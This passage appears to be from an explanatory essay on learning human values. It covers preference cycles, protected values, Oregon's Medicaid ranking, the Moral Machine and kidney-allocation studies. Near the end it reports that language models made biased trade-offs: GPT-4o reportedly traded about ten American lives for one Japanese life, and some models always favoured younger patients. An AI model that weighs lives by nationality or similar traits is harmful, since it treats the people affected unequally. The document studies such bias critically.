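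If the data contain each pair equally often, each candidate wins half of its comparisons. A Bradley–Terry fit matches predicted wins to actual wins, so it gives all three candidates the same score. The model therefore predicts an even split on every pair, although the manager answers each pair the same way every time. The loss per comparison is ln 2, or about 0.69, the same as for a coin toss. If A and C appeared together twice as often as the other pairs, the scores would be about 0.42 for A, 0 for B and −0.42 for C. The model would then predict that the manager picks A over B 60% of the time, although she always picks B.

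Amos Tversky tested for such cycles in 1969, with five gambles whose prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 as the chance of winning rose from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24. Neighbouring gambles differed so little in the chance of winning that people could ignore this and take the bigger prize, but the difference between the first and last gambles was hard to ignore. Most of his eight participants produced cycles. He had selected them because an earlier session suggested they might, so the experiment shows that stable cycles exist but gives little evidence of how common they are. Later researchers have disputed some of that evidence.

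Fang and colleagues explain that a family of models based on score differences has a property called strong stochastic transitivity. If people choose A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, these models imply that they choose A over C at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two. Replacing the Bradley–Terry formula with another curve from this family doesn't remove that constraint.

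To represent a cycle, a model needs something besides a single score. One way is to give each option two further numbers, x and y:

ln(odds of A over B) = s(A) − s(B) + x(A) × y(B) − y(A) × x(B)

The added part changes sign when A and B swap places, so the odds stay consistent. If x and y are coordinates on a map, the manager's three candidates can be evenly spaced around a circle. With equal s for all three and a radius of about 1.59, each candidate beats the next one round the circle 90% of the time. More coordinates allow more complicated patterns. Fang and colleagues describe a related approach that estimates the whole table of choice rates directly and fills in missing pairs by assuming the table has a simple structure. These models fit more patterns than a single score does, but they have more numbers to estimate, so they need more data or stronger assumptions.

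They also leave open what a system should do, because a cycle has no best option. A proposal called Nash learning from human feedback treats the problem as a game and looks for a mix of options that no alternative beats more than half the time. In that mix, each of the manager's candidates gets a one-third chance. This may suit a chatbot, which can vary its answers, but filling a single job this way means drawing lots, and the manager might prefer to reconsider her 15-point rule.

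### Values that people refuse to trade

The people in these examples were all willing to make trade-offs, even if they did so inconsistently. But people say they would not give up certain values for any benefit, particularly money. Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca studied such values in *Protected Values* (1997), asking about acts such as destroying natural forests. People who rejected an act whatever its benefits also tended to say that the amount of harm made little difference, so that destroying a small forest was as wrong as destroying a large one.

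Such a value, taken literally, breaks the continuity condition. Suppose someone prefers her forest plus $100 to her forest alone, and her forest alone to any sum of money without it. Continuity requires that some gamble between the best and the worst of these be as good to her as keeping the forest for certain. But if she won't risk the forest at any odds for $100, no such gamble exists.

Some preferences cannot be represented by any numerical function, even when no gambles are involved. Suppose two attributes vary continuously, and a person will not accept any loss of the first for any gain in the second. Each level of the first attribute then needs its own range of scores to rank different amounts of the second, and these ranges cannot overlap. Each range must contain a fraction that no other range contains, but a continuous scale has more levels than there are fractions, so the levels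 cannot all have separate ranges.

An absolute ban is hard to live by, however, because nearly every action carries some risk. A cyclist who refused any risk of injuring a pedestrian, however much time it saved, could never ride to work. In later experiments, Baron and Leshner found that many people gave up absolute positions after thinking of counterexamples, or when the harm was very small or unlikely. A very large finite weight on the harm describes these people's preferences better than an infinite one. For example, a cyclist who weighted an injury at 10 million minutes would accept a one in 100 million risk of causing one if riding saved more than six seconds.

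For other values, people object to even considering a trade. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Philip Tetlock and colleagues described a hospital administrator who had to decide whether to spend a million dollars on saving a boy's life or on other hospital needs. They called this a taboo trade-off because it weighs a life against money. People thought worse of the administrator if he took a long time to decide, even when he chose to save the boy. When he had to choose between two boys' lives, people thought better of him if he took a long time. A score for an outcome cannot capture this difference unless the outcome is defined to include how the decision was made.

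### Options that no scale ranks

Refusing to trade one value for another is one sign that the two lack a common measure. The philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. He argues that being unwilling to exchange friends for money is part of being a friend, and doesn't mean that friendship is worth more than any sum of money. Many people live modestly and would not consider themselves failures for choosing money over a chance to make new friends.

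Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy, where she faces a serious risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option, yet not consider them equally good. They call this a preferential gap, and cite experiments from 2019 and 2023 as evidence that people have incomplete preferences.

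The best-known case against treating gaps as ties is the small-improvement argument. *Aligning AI with Human Values* (Chang, 2025) applies it to a choice between donating to Oxfam and donating to the Against Malaria Foundation, where neither donation seems better. If the two donations were exactly equal, they would have the same score, and adding 100 mosquito nets to the second would make it score higher than the first. Yet a thoughtful donor may still think that neither is better. If the donor is right, the original donations were not equal.

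One reply is that the donor doesn't know which is better, and 100 nets are too few to overcome her uncertainty. Chang answers that someone tasting two teas is the authority on which tastes better to her now, yet she may find that neither does, even after one is slightly improved. Another reply is that "better" is vague, as "bus" is when an algorithm has to label a picture of something between a bus and a van. Chang responds that people can settle a vague case by stipulation or by tossing a coin, but that nobody should decide that way whether a child goes into foster care.

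Chang argues that such options are on a par, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. For example, one job candidate, Arun, is highly productive but a poor team player, while another, Bing, is less productive but excellent in a team. Their strengths are very different in kind, but their overall value is similar. They are still comparable, so a committee can choose between them for good reasons.

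The argument that the options aren't equal is stronger than the argument that they are on a par. A taster's judgement of her own experience could be imprecise, and a decision may be too important for a coin toss even when the candidates are equal. Chang accepts that a mathematical framework that allows for hard cases could fit several philosophical interpretations. The main point for value learning is that a single score forces these cases into a ranking or an exact tie.

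Comparison data can reveal the problem if they include the right pairs. Suppose people choose the improved donation over the original 99% of the time, but split 50–50 between the original and Oxfam, and choose the improved donation over Oxfam only 51% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would require at least 99% for the last pair. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons predicts that people choose the improved donation over Oxfam, and Oxfam over the original, about 68% of the time each, even though people split almost evenly on both pairs.

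A set of value functions can leave two options unranked if one counts as better only when all the functions agree. Suppose Arun scores 9 for productivity and 3 for teamwork, and Bing scores 4 and 8. A committee thinks any weight on productivity between 40% and 60% is reasonable, with the rest on teamwork.

| Candidate | 40% on productivity | 60% on productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Arun | 5.4 | 6.6 |
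| Arun with productivity of 9.5 | 5.6 | 6.9 |
| Bing | 6.4 | 5.6 |

The improved Arun beats the original Arun at every weight but doesn't beat Bing at every weight, as the small-improvement argument requires. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several similar representations, including rewards with a separate number for each value.

### Preferences about one's own preferences

People also have views about what they want. Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), distinguished first-order desires, such as an addict's desire for a drug, from second-order desires, such as the addict's desire not to want it. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, uses this example to argue that a utility function is a poor definition of human values. If the addict takes the drug whenever he can, a utility function fitted to his choices gives the drug a high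 score and does not represent his desire not to want it.

Sotala also describes a task called Less Is More, in which children point at one of two trays of treats and receive the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and get the one with two, even though they understand the rule. Under revealed preference, this choice would mean that they prefer fewer treats. He also cites evidence that wanting and liking depend on different processes in the brain, so researchers can suppress one without the other. Kleinberg models a similar conflict between two selves but specifies in advance which self's preferences count.

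### The case against utility functions

Utility functions still dominate research on aligning AI with human values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers in this area. Of these, 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values, 87% used some form of utility maximisation, and 79% never defined values. The review selected papers that cited four influential papers on learning from human feedback and related methods, which partly explains why so many used utility maximisation.

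The critics make two different complaints. The first is that preferences are the wrong thing to learn. Chang points out that a narcissist's preferences could be well informed and perfectly consistent without reflecting anything worth valuing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a preference shows only that one option ranks above another, which gives little guidance in new situations unless the reasons behind it are also known. Sotala illustrates this with American property law, which once gave landowners control of everything above their land. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress and the Supreme Court limited this right, presumably because owners had little to lose and everyone could gain from air travel. A system that had learned only that people favoured the old rule could not have predicted that they would accept the change.

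The other complaint is about putting preferences on a single numerical scale. Such a scale measures a liking for a certain sweet and a religious ban on pork in the same units, although people treat only the first as negotiable. It also cannot represent gaps in a person's preferences. Someone who accepts the earlier complaint could still use a utility function built from considered judgements instead of raw choices. The defences below mostly answer the complaint about numerical scales.

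### Describing outcomes more finely

One defence is that the apparent inconsistencies come from describing outcomes too crudely. Giving up a mug is a different outcome from never having owned it. A person who sells out a friend for $1,000 gains the money and loses the friend, but she also becomes someone who betrays her friends. Once the description includes such facts, a numerical function can represent the choice.

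This works well for the taboo trade-offs, and for reference points when the sense of loss matters to the person. It also answers the objection, reported by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, that reward functions can't express the value of keeping a promise because they add up rewards for separate moments. They can if each moment's description includes the promise.

If outcomes can be redescribed without limit, a utility function can fit any set of choices. The manager's cycle disappears if "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C" count as different outcomes. With ten candidates, this gives 90 outcomes and only 45 possible comparisons, so each outcome appears in exactly one. The function then fits every choice perfectly, but no choice helps predict another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the same point more generally, noting that even an agent that does nothing maximises some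 utility function. Finer descriptions are therefore useful only when they add details the person cares about. Few people, for example, would say that a good pen becomes better when a worse one is on the table. Which details matter is itself a question about the person's values.

### Exploiting inconsistent people

Defenders also argue that inconsistency costs money. Suppose the hiring manager has signed A and would pay a recruiter $100 to swap any candidate for one she prefers. She pays to replace A with B, then B with C, then C with A, and ends up with A again, $300 poorer. Preference reversals can also cost money. Suppose someone owns the safe bet and would choose it over the long shot, but values the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $7. She could sell the safe bet for $4, buy the long shot for $7, and then swap the long shot for the safe bet. She would be $3 poorer, provided she bought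 and sold at the prices she named.

This is a good reason not to build an AI system that acts on a cycle, but it is much less helpful for learning what the manager values, because it doesn't show which of her three judgements is wrong. A different candidate comes first depending on which judgement she gives up. The ranking becomes A, C, B if she gives up preferring B to A, B, A, C if she gives up preferring C to B, and C, B, A if she gives up preferring A to C.

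There is more disagreement about whether the argument also rules out preferential gaps. Suppose a committee swaps the improved Arun for Bing, since it prefers neither. It then swaps Bing for the original Arun for the same reason, and ends up with a candidate it likes less than the one it started with. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses this kind of argument to defend completeness, then relies on completeness to defend the other conditions.

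They also report Elliott Thornley's reply that the committee can protect itself by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. It gave up the improved Arun, so it should refuse the original. Sami Petersen turned this idea into a formal rule and showed that it prevents such losses. The dispute depends on whether a rational agent may take past offers into account. Gustafsson holds that only the options still available should matter. But remembering what one has turned down seems a reasonable precaution, and the rule prevents the loss that was supposed to show that completeness is necessary. So the argument works against cyclic preferences, at least for people who would keep paying for swaps, but it doesn't show that every pair of options needs a ranking.

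### Errors that people would correct

The remaining defence is that some of these patterns are mistakes, which a good value learner should remove. This is most convincing for preference reversals and decoys. The casino players had money at stake and still priced long-shot bets by the size of the prize, and Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that such shortcuts could misrepresent a person's underlying values. That assumes people have underlying values. The children who pointed at the wrong tray would surely have welcomed a correction too.

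Loss aversion can reflect a real preference or a mistake. A seller who has grown fond of a mug has made no mistake, but someone who accepts an offer described as a gain and rejects the same offer described as a loss probably has. A researcher would have to ask the manager about her cycle of preferences, because she might drop it once someone shows it to her, or she might insist that a 10-point difference on an ability test means nothing and a 20-point difference means something.

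Correction works least well for protected values and hard choices. After reflection, some people relax an absolute ban, but others keep it. If Chang is right, a committee with perfect information about Arun and Bing could still find that neither is better, so there may be no error to correct. A learner that still assigned a number to the comparison would add a preference that the committee doesn't have.

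This defence also relies on preferences about preferences, which choices don't reveal. Deciding that the addict's error is his drug use, and not his wish to stop, requires knowing which desire he thinks should guide him. He may be able to say if asked, but his behaviour alone is consistent with either reading.

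## What happens when moral judgements are turned into a formula

Whether to correct people's judgements or follow them matters in practice when a formula helps decide who gets medical treatment. In 1990 Oregon ranked treatments partly by what the public had said about health, and the ranking was so unpopular that officials replaced it. Researchers have since fitted formulas to people's judgements about driverless cars and kidney transplants, and tested how well such formulas reflect what people think.

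### Oregon's ranking of treatments

Oregon wanted to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance for low-income Americans, to more people and pay for it by covering fewer treatments. A commission had to rank pairs of conditions and treatments, such as pneumonia and antibiotics. The legislature would then fund the list from the top down until the money ran out.

Hadorn, in *Oregon priority setting process*, gives the standard rule for such a ranking, which is to divide the cost of each treatment by its expected health benefit. The commission's draft of May 1990 used

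priority rating = cost / (gain in quality of life × years the gain lasts)

A low rating put a treatment high on the list. Quality of life was scored from 0 for death to 1 for good health. Doctors estimated how patients would fare with and without treatment, and the public's answers determined how much each symptom or limitation lowered the score. According to *The Oregon Plan*, a paper written before the state enacted the scheme, these weights came from a telephone survey of 1,000 people. The commission also consulted the public at meetings, but those who came were not representative of the state.

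The draft covered more than 1,600 pairs. Hadorn's 1991 article *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon* gives the rankings that became notorious:

| Treatment | Cost | Gain in quality of life | Years | Rating | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capping a tooth | $38.10 | 0.08 | 4 | 117.6 | 371 |
| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | $4,015 | 0.71 | 48 | 117.8 | 372 |
| Splints for a jaw-joint disorder | $98.51 | 0.16 | 5 | 122.2 | 376 |
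| Removing an inflamed appendix | $5,744 | 0.97 | 48 | 122.5 | 377 |

Ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo grows outside the womb, and appendicitis can both be fatal, yet the draft ranked surgery for each just below minor treatments. Surgery for an ectopic pregnancy gains the equivalent of about 34 years of good health (0.71 × 48), while capping a tooth gains about 0.32 years. But one operation costs the state as much as capping 105 teeth, which together produce almost the same gain. The formula cannot represent the view that saving a life matters more than capping any number of teeth.

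The commission abandoned the draft and sorted treatments into 17 broad categories, which it ranked by judgement. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery came first, maternity care second, and treatments that bring little or no improvement last. Within each category, the commission ranked treatments using data on outcomes, and the commissioners then moved individual items by hand where the order seemed unreasonable. Hadorn explains that the method no longer used cost directly. Dixon and Welch (1991) report in *Priority setting* that the completed list had 714 pairs.

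Experts disagreed about what had gone wrong. Some blamed technical flaws and measurement error. Hadorn argued that better data would not have saved the list, because cost-effectiveness ignores the "rule of rescue", people's wish to prioritize those whose lives are in danger. Baron and Ubel (2001), in *The desire to revise a priority list based on cost-effectiveness*, also describe an intermediate position, that the commission could have kept the formula if it had asked a different survey question. Suppose someone rates a condition as halfway between death and good health, but would rather save 25 lives than cure 100 people of it. The first answer implies that a cure is worth half a life, while the second implies that it is worth less than a quarter. Oregon's survey collected the first kind of answer, but the state used the list to make choices of the second kind.

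Small errors in rating minor problems can greatly change a treatment's place on the list. In a study that Baron and Ubel cite, people rated life with a small cyst on the hand, which needs an aspirin once a month, at 92 on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (perfect health). Taken literally, that rating makes twelve such cysts about as bad as a death. If Oregon's respondents also overstated how bad minor problems are, and the true gain from a capped tooth was 0.04 instead of 0.08, the tooth's rating should have been 235, far down the list. Lowering the gain from surgery by the same 0.04 changes its rating only from 118 to 125.

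Baron and Ubel then tested whether people would accept a ranking made from their own answers. Seventy people rated 16 treatments, with the cost of each shown, and then saw the resulting ranking. Forty-seven wanted to change it, and they tended to move up the treatments with high benefits and high costs. Baron and Ubel attribute this to a prominence effect, in which people weigh all the attributes when they rate a treatment but look mainly at the most important one when they compare treatments on a list. The tendency to move these treatments up was weaker when people first had to say whether a treatment did more or less than half as much good as preventing a death, a step meant to correct exaggerated ratings of minor problems.

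People in this experiment objected to rankings that contained none of Oregon's errors, so faulty cost data cannot be the whole explanation. But the correlation between a treatment's cost and people's wish to move it up averaged only 0.11, so the prominence effect leaves most of the revisions unexplained. Oregon's draft probably had both distorted ratings and a formula that let many small benefits outweigh saving a life. The commissioners' hand corrections dealt with both problems at once, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

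In August 1992 the federal government refused to approve the plan, partly because it thought the survey weights would discriminate against disabled patients, since most of the people rating life with a disability didn't have one. It approved a revised version the next year. An advocate's 2024 letter to Oregon legislators, *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, cites that refusal to support a bill against ranking treatments by this kind of measure.

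### Driverless cars

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a website, the Moral Machine, to ask a much larger public about a rarer situation, in which a driverless car's brakes have failed and it will kill one of two groups whichever way it goes. Visitors chose which group to spare. The groups differed in number, species, age, sex, fitness and social status, in whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Some choices also required the car to swerve. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2018 that the site had collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

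Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues used these data in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018). They fitted a set of weights to the choices of each of 1.3 million people, averaged the weights into one model, and proposed that a car facing a dilemma use the model in place of a vote among them. Averaging makes the decision fast, but it can turn a minority's preference into a rule. Suppose 70% of voters give youth no weight and 30% give it a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.3, so when two groups differ only in age, the system always spares the younger one.

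An actual vote with only two options would give the same result. If the 70% picked at random, the younger group would get 35% of the votes from them and 30% from the rest, for a total of 65%. Most of these voters want to ignore age, but they can't vote for that.

Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray made this objection in *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). They asked people similar questions but added the option of treating the two groups equally, and many people chose it. The main problem in this case is therefore the forced choice. The Moral Machine's results show which way people lean when they have to discriminate, but not whether they want cars to discriminate at all. A designer who must program the car to do something could argue that these leanings are still relevant. That seems reasonable for the number of lives, where treating each person equally arguably favours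 the larger group. The argument is weaker for age or social status, because a car can ignore them.

The dilemmas also omitted the uncertainty of a real accident. Visitors knew who would die, whereas a car would have to estimate the chances and usually couldn't determine anyone's age or occupation. A weight learned from cases where death was certain doesn't show how people would want a car to balance a small risk to several people against a larger risk to one.

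### Weights for kidney patients

Researchers have applied the same approach to food donations, antibiotics and elections, as Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) describe in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* The studies of kidney transplants are especially useful because later studies tested assumptions made in earlier ones.

Some kidney patients have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but medically incompatible. Kidney exchanges arrange swaps among these patient-donor pairs, often using an algorithm. Committees usually set the algorithm's priorities. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues tried to derive these priorities from public judgements instead.

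The researchers asked 100 people to name attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider. Age came up 80 times, but the researchers had mentioned it as an example. Health behaviour such as drinking came up 53 times, general health 44 times, and dependents such as children only 18 times, so they kept the three most common. They combined these into eight patient profiles, and another 289 people chose between the profiles in all 28 possible pairs. The table shows four of the eight, with Bradley–Terry scores relative to the most popular profile.

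| Patient | Comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 30, rarely drinks, otherwise healthy | 94.0% | 1 |
| Aged 30, rarely drinks, skin cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| Aged 70, rarely drinks, otherwise healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| Aged 70, drinks heavily, skin cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

These scores are the exponentials of the ones used earlier, so the model predicts that people choose the first patient over the second with probability 1 / (1 + 0.236), or 81%. An algorithm that treated the scores as amounts of value would make appalling trade-offs, such as saving one patient of the first kind instead of four of the second kind, or instead of 361 of the last.

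Freedman and colleagues saw this danger, and noted that they had never asked anyone to compare different numbers of patients. Their algorithm therefore finds the largest number of transplants first and uses the scores only to break ties. In simulations of five years of matching, it found kidneys for about 62% of patients, the same as an algorithm without priorities, but it matched the most popular profile nearly twice as often as the least popular. Most of the difference was among patients with hard-to-match blood types. When the researchers replaced the scores with almost equal ones in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, the results hardly changed. The exact scores matter little when they only break ties, so a formula that would be dangerous as a complete value function can be fairly safe in a limited role.

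### What people mean by flipping a coin

Freedman and colleagues required an answer to every question. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, tested how that requirement affects the data. They gave two groups 15 choices between kidney patients. The 60 people in the first group had to choose a patient, while the 62 in the second could also flip a coin, and did so in 30% of cases.

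If people flip a coin only when they see no difference, then giving each patient half of the coin-flip votes should reproduce the forced result. If coin flips tell us nothing about people's preferences, leaving them out should reproduce it. Neither did:

| Group | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced to choose | 751 | 149 | 83% |
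| Coin allowed, flips left out | 581 | 74 | 89% |
| Coin allowed, flips split evenly | 718.5 | 211.5 | 77% |

If the two groups were otherwise alike, these figures imply that people who would have flipped a coin picked the more popular patient about 71% of the time when they had to choose. They leaned one way but preferred not to decide on that basis. McElfresh and colleagues give an example of two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. When people had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most flipped a coin when they could. A reward model trained on the forced answers would learn a strong preference for the lighter drinker, even though most people think this difference should not decide who gets a kidney.

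A second experiment looked at why people are indecisive. Two groups of 132 people each judged 40 pairs of patients, and again only one group could flip a coin. The researchers compared several models that add a score for flipping the coin. In the simplest, the score for choosing A is the difference in value between A and B, the score for choosing B is the reverse, and the score for the coin is a fixed number. The chance of each response is proportional to the exponential of its score. With a difference of 0.5 and a coin score of 1, a person picks A 33% of the time, B 12%, and the coin 55%. Without the coin, the same model predicts 73% for A and 27% for B, and the forced choices don't show that the person would usually have declined to choose.

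This model best fitted 29 of the 106 people who flipped the coin at least once. For another 22, the best model had them flip it when both patients seemed deserving. For 11, the best model had them flip it when the difference was large, which is hard to make sense of. Each classification rests on only 20 answers, with another 20 for testing, so some are probably wrong. But together they make it doubtful that any single interpretation of a tie fits everyone, including the usual one, which counts it as half a vote for each side.

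### Answers that change between sessions

Even a survey with a coin option usually asks each question once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people to judge kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions, including six that were repeated every time in a different layout. The researchers analysed only the people who answered at least half of the questions, which left 19 of the 30 recruits in the first study and 52 of the 82 in the second.

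In the second study, people nearly always repeated their answers to three easy questions. On three questions that divided the group, they changed from their own usual answer 12% to 14% of the time. That is substantial, since someone answering at random would do so at most 50% of the time. Only five of the 52 people answered all six questions the same way every time.

People don't seem to have changed their answers out of carelessness. They took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, averaging 11 to 14 seconds compared with 9 to 10. They also changed their answers more often when weights fitted to their own answers gave the two patients similar scores. Some may have had no preference between the patients, in which case a changed answer doesn't mean their values changed. The study didn't let people choose to flip a coin, so its results can't distinguish indifference from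 a change of mind.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. As a benchmark, they did the same with answers generated by one fixed rule applied every time.

| Models compared | Agreement, first study | Agreement, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Same fixed rule, different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |
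| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Different people, all sessions combined | 75.2% | 73.4% |

Models of the same person disagreed on about a fifth of the pairs. More than half of that disagreement also appeared with the fixed rule, so it probably comes from fitting a model to so few answers. The remaining 7 to 9 percentage points suggest people changed how they decided, although their rules may also have been harder to learn than the fixed rule.

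The researchers were surprised that people agreed with themselves only about 6 points more than with one another. This comparison probably understates people's consistency, because each model of a whole person had up to ten times as much data as a model of one session.

Unstable judgements make values harder to learn. Questions about closely matched patients reveal the most about someone's trade-off rates, but people also waver most on these questions. Repeating them would show a researcher which answers are firm. Averaging the repeated answers would give a more precise estimate, but could hide that the person was undecided.

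### How people say they decide

Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public between January and July 2024 to find out how they reach these judgements. Twelve considered dependents relevant, although few people had mentioned them in the earlier open-ended survey. That survey's question may have led people to think of medical attributes instead. Freedman and colleagues had suspected the same of some other attributes they left out.

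In the interviews, participants also described ways of deciding that a weighted sum of attributes cannot represent. Half of them used thresholds or otherwise changed an attribute before considering it. Some counted any number of dependents the same, because they thought losing a parent is terrible whether it happens to one child or two. Others considered waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Two thought children mattered only if the children or the patient were young.

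A better formula can handle these examples. It can record whether a patient has dependents instead of how many, which captures the first example, and count dependents only for younger patients, which captures the last. Other strategies are harder to capture. One participant compared years of life first and considered dependents only if the years were close. Like the hiring manager's rule about small differences in ability, this strategy can lead to a cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce.

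Participants often said that assigning weights came closest to what they did, but they could only rank the attributes by importance and couldn't give them precise weights. Four changed their minds during the interview about whether an attribute mattered. One had decided to ignore how many hours a patient could work after a transplant, then began to treat it as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some wanted more information about the patients.

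Twenty interviews can't establish how common these strategies are, and people may describe their reasoning inaccurately. Some interviewees described the policy they would recommend instead of how they had chosen. Simple models can predict choices fairly well without reproducing the reasoning behind them. In Boerstler and colleagues' data, adding each patient's actual attributes to a model that used only the differences between patients hardly improved its fit. The interviews are therefore stronger evidence that a weighted sum misdescribes how people decide than that a weighted sum often picks the wrong patient.

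### Comparing language models with people

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) put questions from three of these studies to language models released in 2024 and 2025. Like people, the models favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers when nothing else differed. But they often combined the attributes differently from people. Several put light drinking ahead of youth, while people did the opposite, and two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of the other attributes. On the questions that had divided people in Boerstler and colleagues' study, most models often sided with the minority.

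The models' answers also varied much less than people's. People chose the less popular patient 17% of the time, but the models did so only 0.2% to 6% of the time and rarely flipped a coin when they could. Some of this difference is expected, because the researchers compared many people with repeated answers from each model, and one person's answers would also vary less than a crowd's. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would also use a single model for all its patients.

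Training four smaller models on 3,960 human choices improved their predictions. The best, Qwen-3-14B, went from correctly predicting 58% to 77% of new forced choices, about as well as a simple decision tree fitted to the same data. The trained models also began to flip a coin instead of deciding, roughly as often as people did. But more than 60% of their coin flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

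### Why use a formula at all

Without a formula, somebody still has to decide, and unaided judgement has many of the same faults. If a person answers the same question differently one time in seven, a patient's chance of getting a kidney depends partly on the day, whereas a formula treats identical patients the same way. People also neglect considerations they regard as important. Baron and Ubel describe a choice between a road safety programme that saves 100 lives for $55 million and one that saves 30 lives for $12 million. People usually chose the first. But when others were asked how many lives the first programme would need to save to be as good as the second, they usually named a number above 100, which implies that the second is better.

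A formula can also make mistakes easier to find. Anyone could see that Oregon's draft ranked a capped tooth above life-saving surgery, and trace the result to particular numbers. Outsiders often cannot follow how committees set priorities for kidney exchanges, so an equally strange trade-off there might go unnoticed. Oregon kept an explicit list for decades after the draft failed. According to the Oregon Health Authority's *Notice of intent* (2026), the state is moving away from the federal waiver that supports the list, with a change due in January 2027, but will still use a transparent, evidence-based process to decide what it covers.

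These advantages depend on how people use the formula. Consistency is a drawback when the formula is wrong, because the same error affects every patient in the same position. Openness helps only if someone looks at the results and has the authority to change them, as Oregon's commissioners did. Of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed, 13 thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and some hoped it would be more impartial than they were. One looked forward to letting the computer "do the cold math" to avoid feeling guilty. But 17 wanted AI used cautiously, with substantial human oversight, and several wanted a person to make the final decision.

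## Trade-offs between lives measured in language models

Language models' choices also imply trade-offs between people, and some look much worse than favouring lighter drinkers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted value functions to the choices of 23 language models and reported that one of them, GPT-4o, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They studied the models' choices rather than people's to find out what training had produced.

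### Fitting a value function to a model

The researchers compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed the model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only A or B as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they tested only some of them. They began with a random selection and then kept adding pairs whose outcomes had similar scores and few comparisons so far.

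To turn the choices into scores, they used a Thurstonian model. Like distributional preference learning, it gives each outcome an average μ and a spread σ, in this case those of a bell curve, and the higher of two random draws wins. This gives

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z.

The Bradley–Terry model also amounts to adding random noise to scores, but its noise follows a slightly different curve and has the same spread for every option. A gap of 1 between two scores therefore always predicts that people choose the higher-scoring option 73% of the time. In the Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome its own spread, the same gap predicts 84% if both spreads are 0.71, and 69% if both are 1.41. An outcome's spread reflects how erratic the choices about it are, but the model still can't represent a cycle,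 such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that the standard rule by which language models pick each word is equivalent to adding noise of the Bradley–Terry kind to internal scores. Some pair of scores therefore always fits any single question with a one-letter answer, so the real test is whether one score per outcome can fit the answers to thousands of questions.

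When Mazeika and colleagues sampled sets of three outcomes, the largest models' choices formed a cycle less than 1% of the time. In more capable models, the score of a gamble also came closer to the average score of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires. The researchers could predict the larger models' choices fairly well from the network's internal activity as it processed each outcome, so the scores reflect something in the model besides its final answers.

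### From curves to exchange rates

To compare lives, the researchers treated each number of people from each country as a separate outcome. They then fitted a curve to the scores for each country:

score = a × ln(number of lives) + b

An exchange rate is the number of lives at which two countries' curves reach the same score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the curves are

Norway: 0.5 × ln N + 0.10

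Tanzania: 0.5 × ln N + 0.45

One Tanzanian life scores 0.45, because ln 1 is zero. Norwegian lives reach that score when 0.5 × ln N = 0.35, so ln N is 0.7 and N is about 2. Mazeika and colleagues give this rate, two lives in Norway for one in Tanzania, as an example of their findings.

If the curves have different slopes, the rate depends on how many lives are being compared. With a slope of 0.6 for Tanzania, one Tanzanian life would still match two Norwegian lives, but 100 Tanzanian lives would match about 506 Norwegian lives. The researchers combined comparisons in both directions to get a single rate for each pair.

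A flat curve also inflates the rate. If both slopes were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the same gap of 0.35 would give a rate of e^3.5, or 33 Norwegian lives for one Tanzanian. An extreme rate may therefore mean that a model strongly favours one group, or that the number of lives barely affects its choices.

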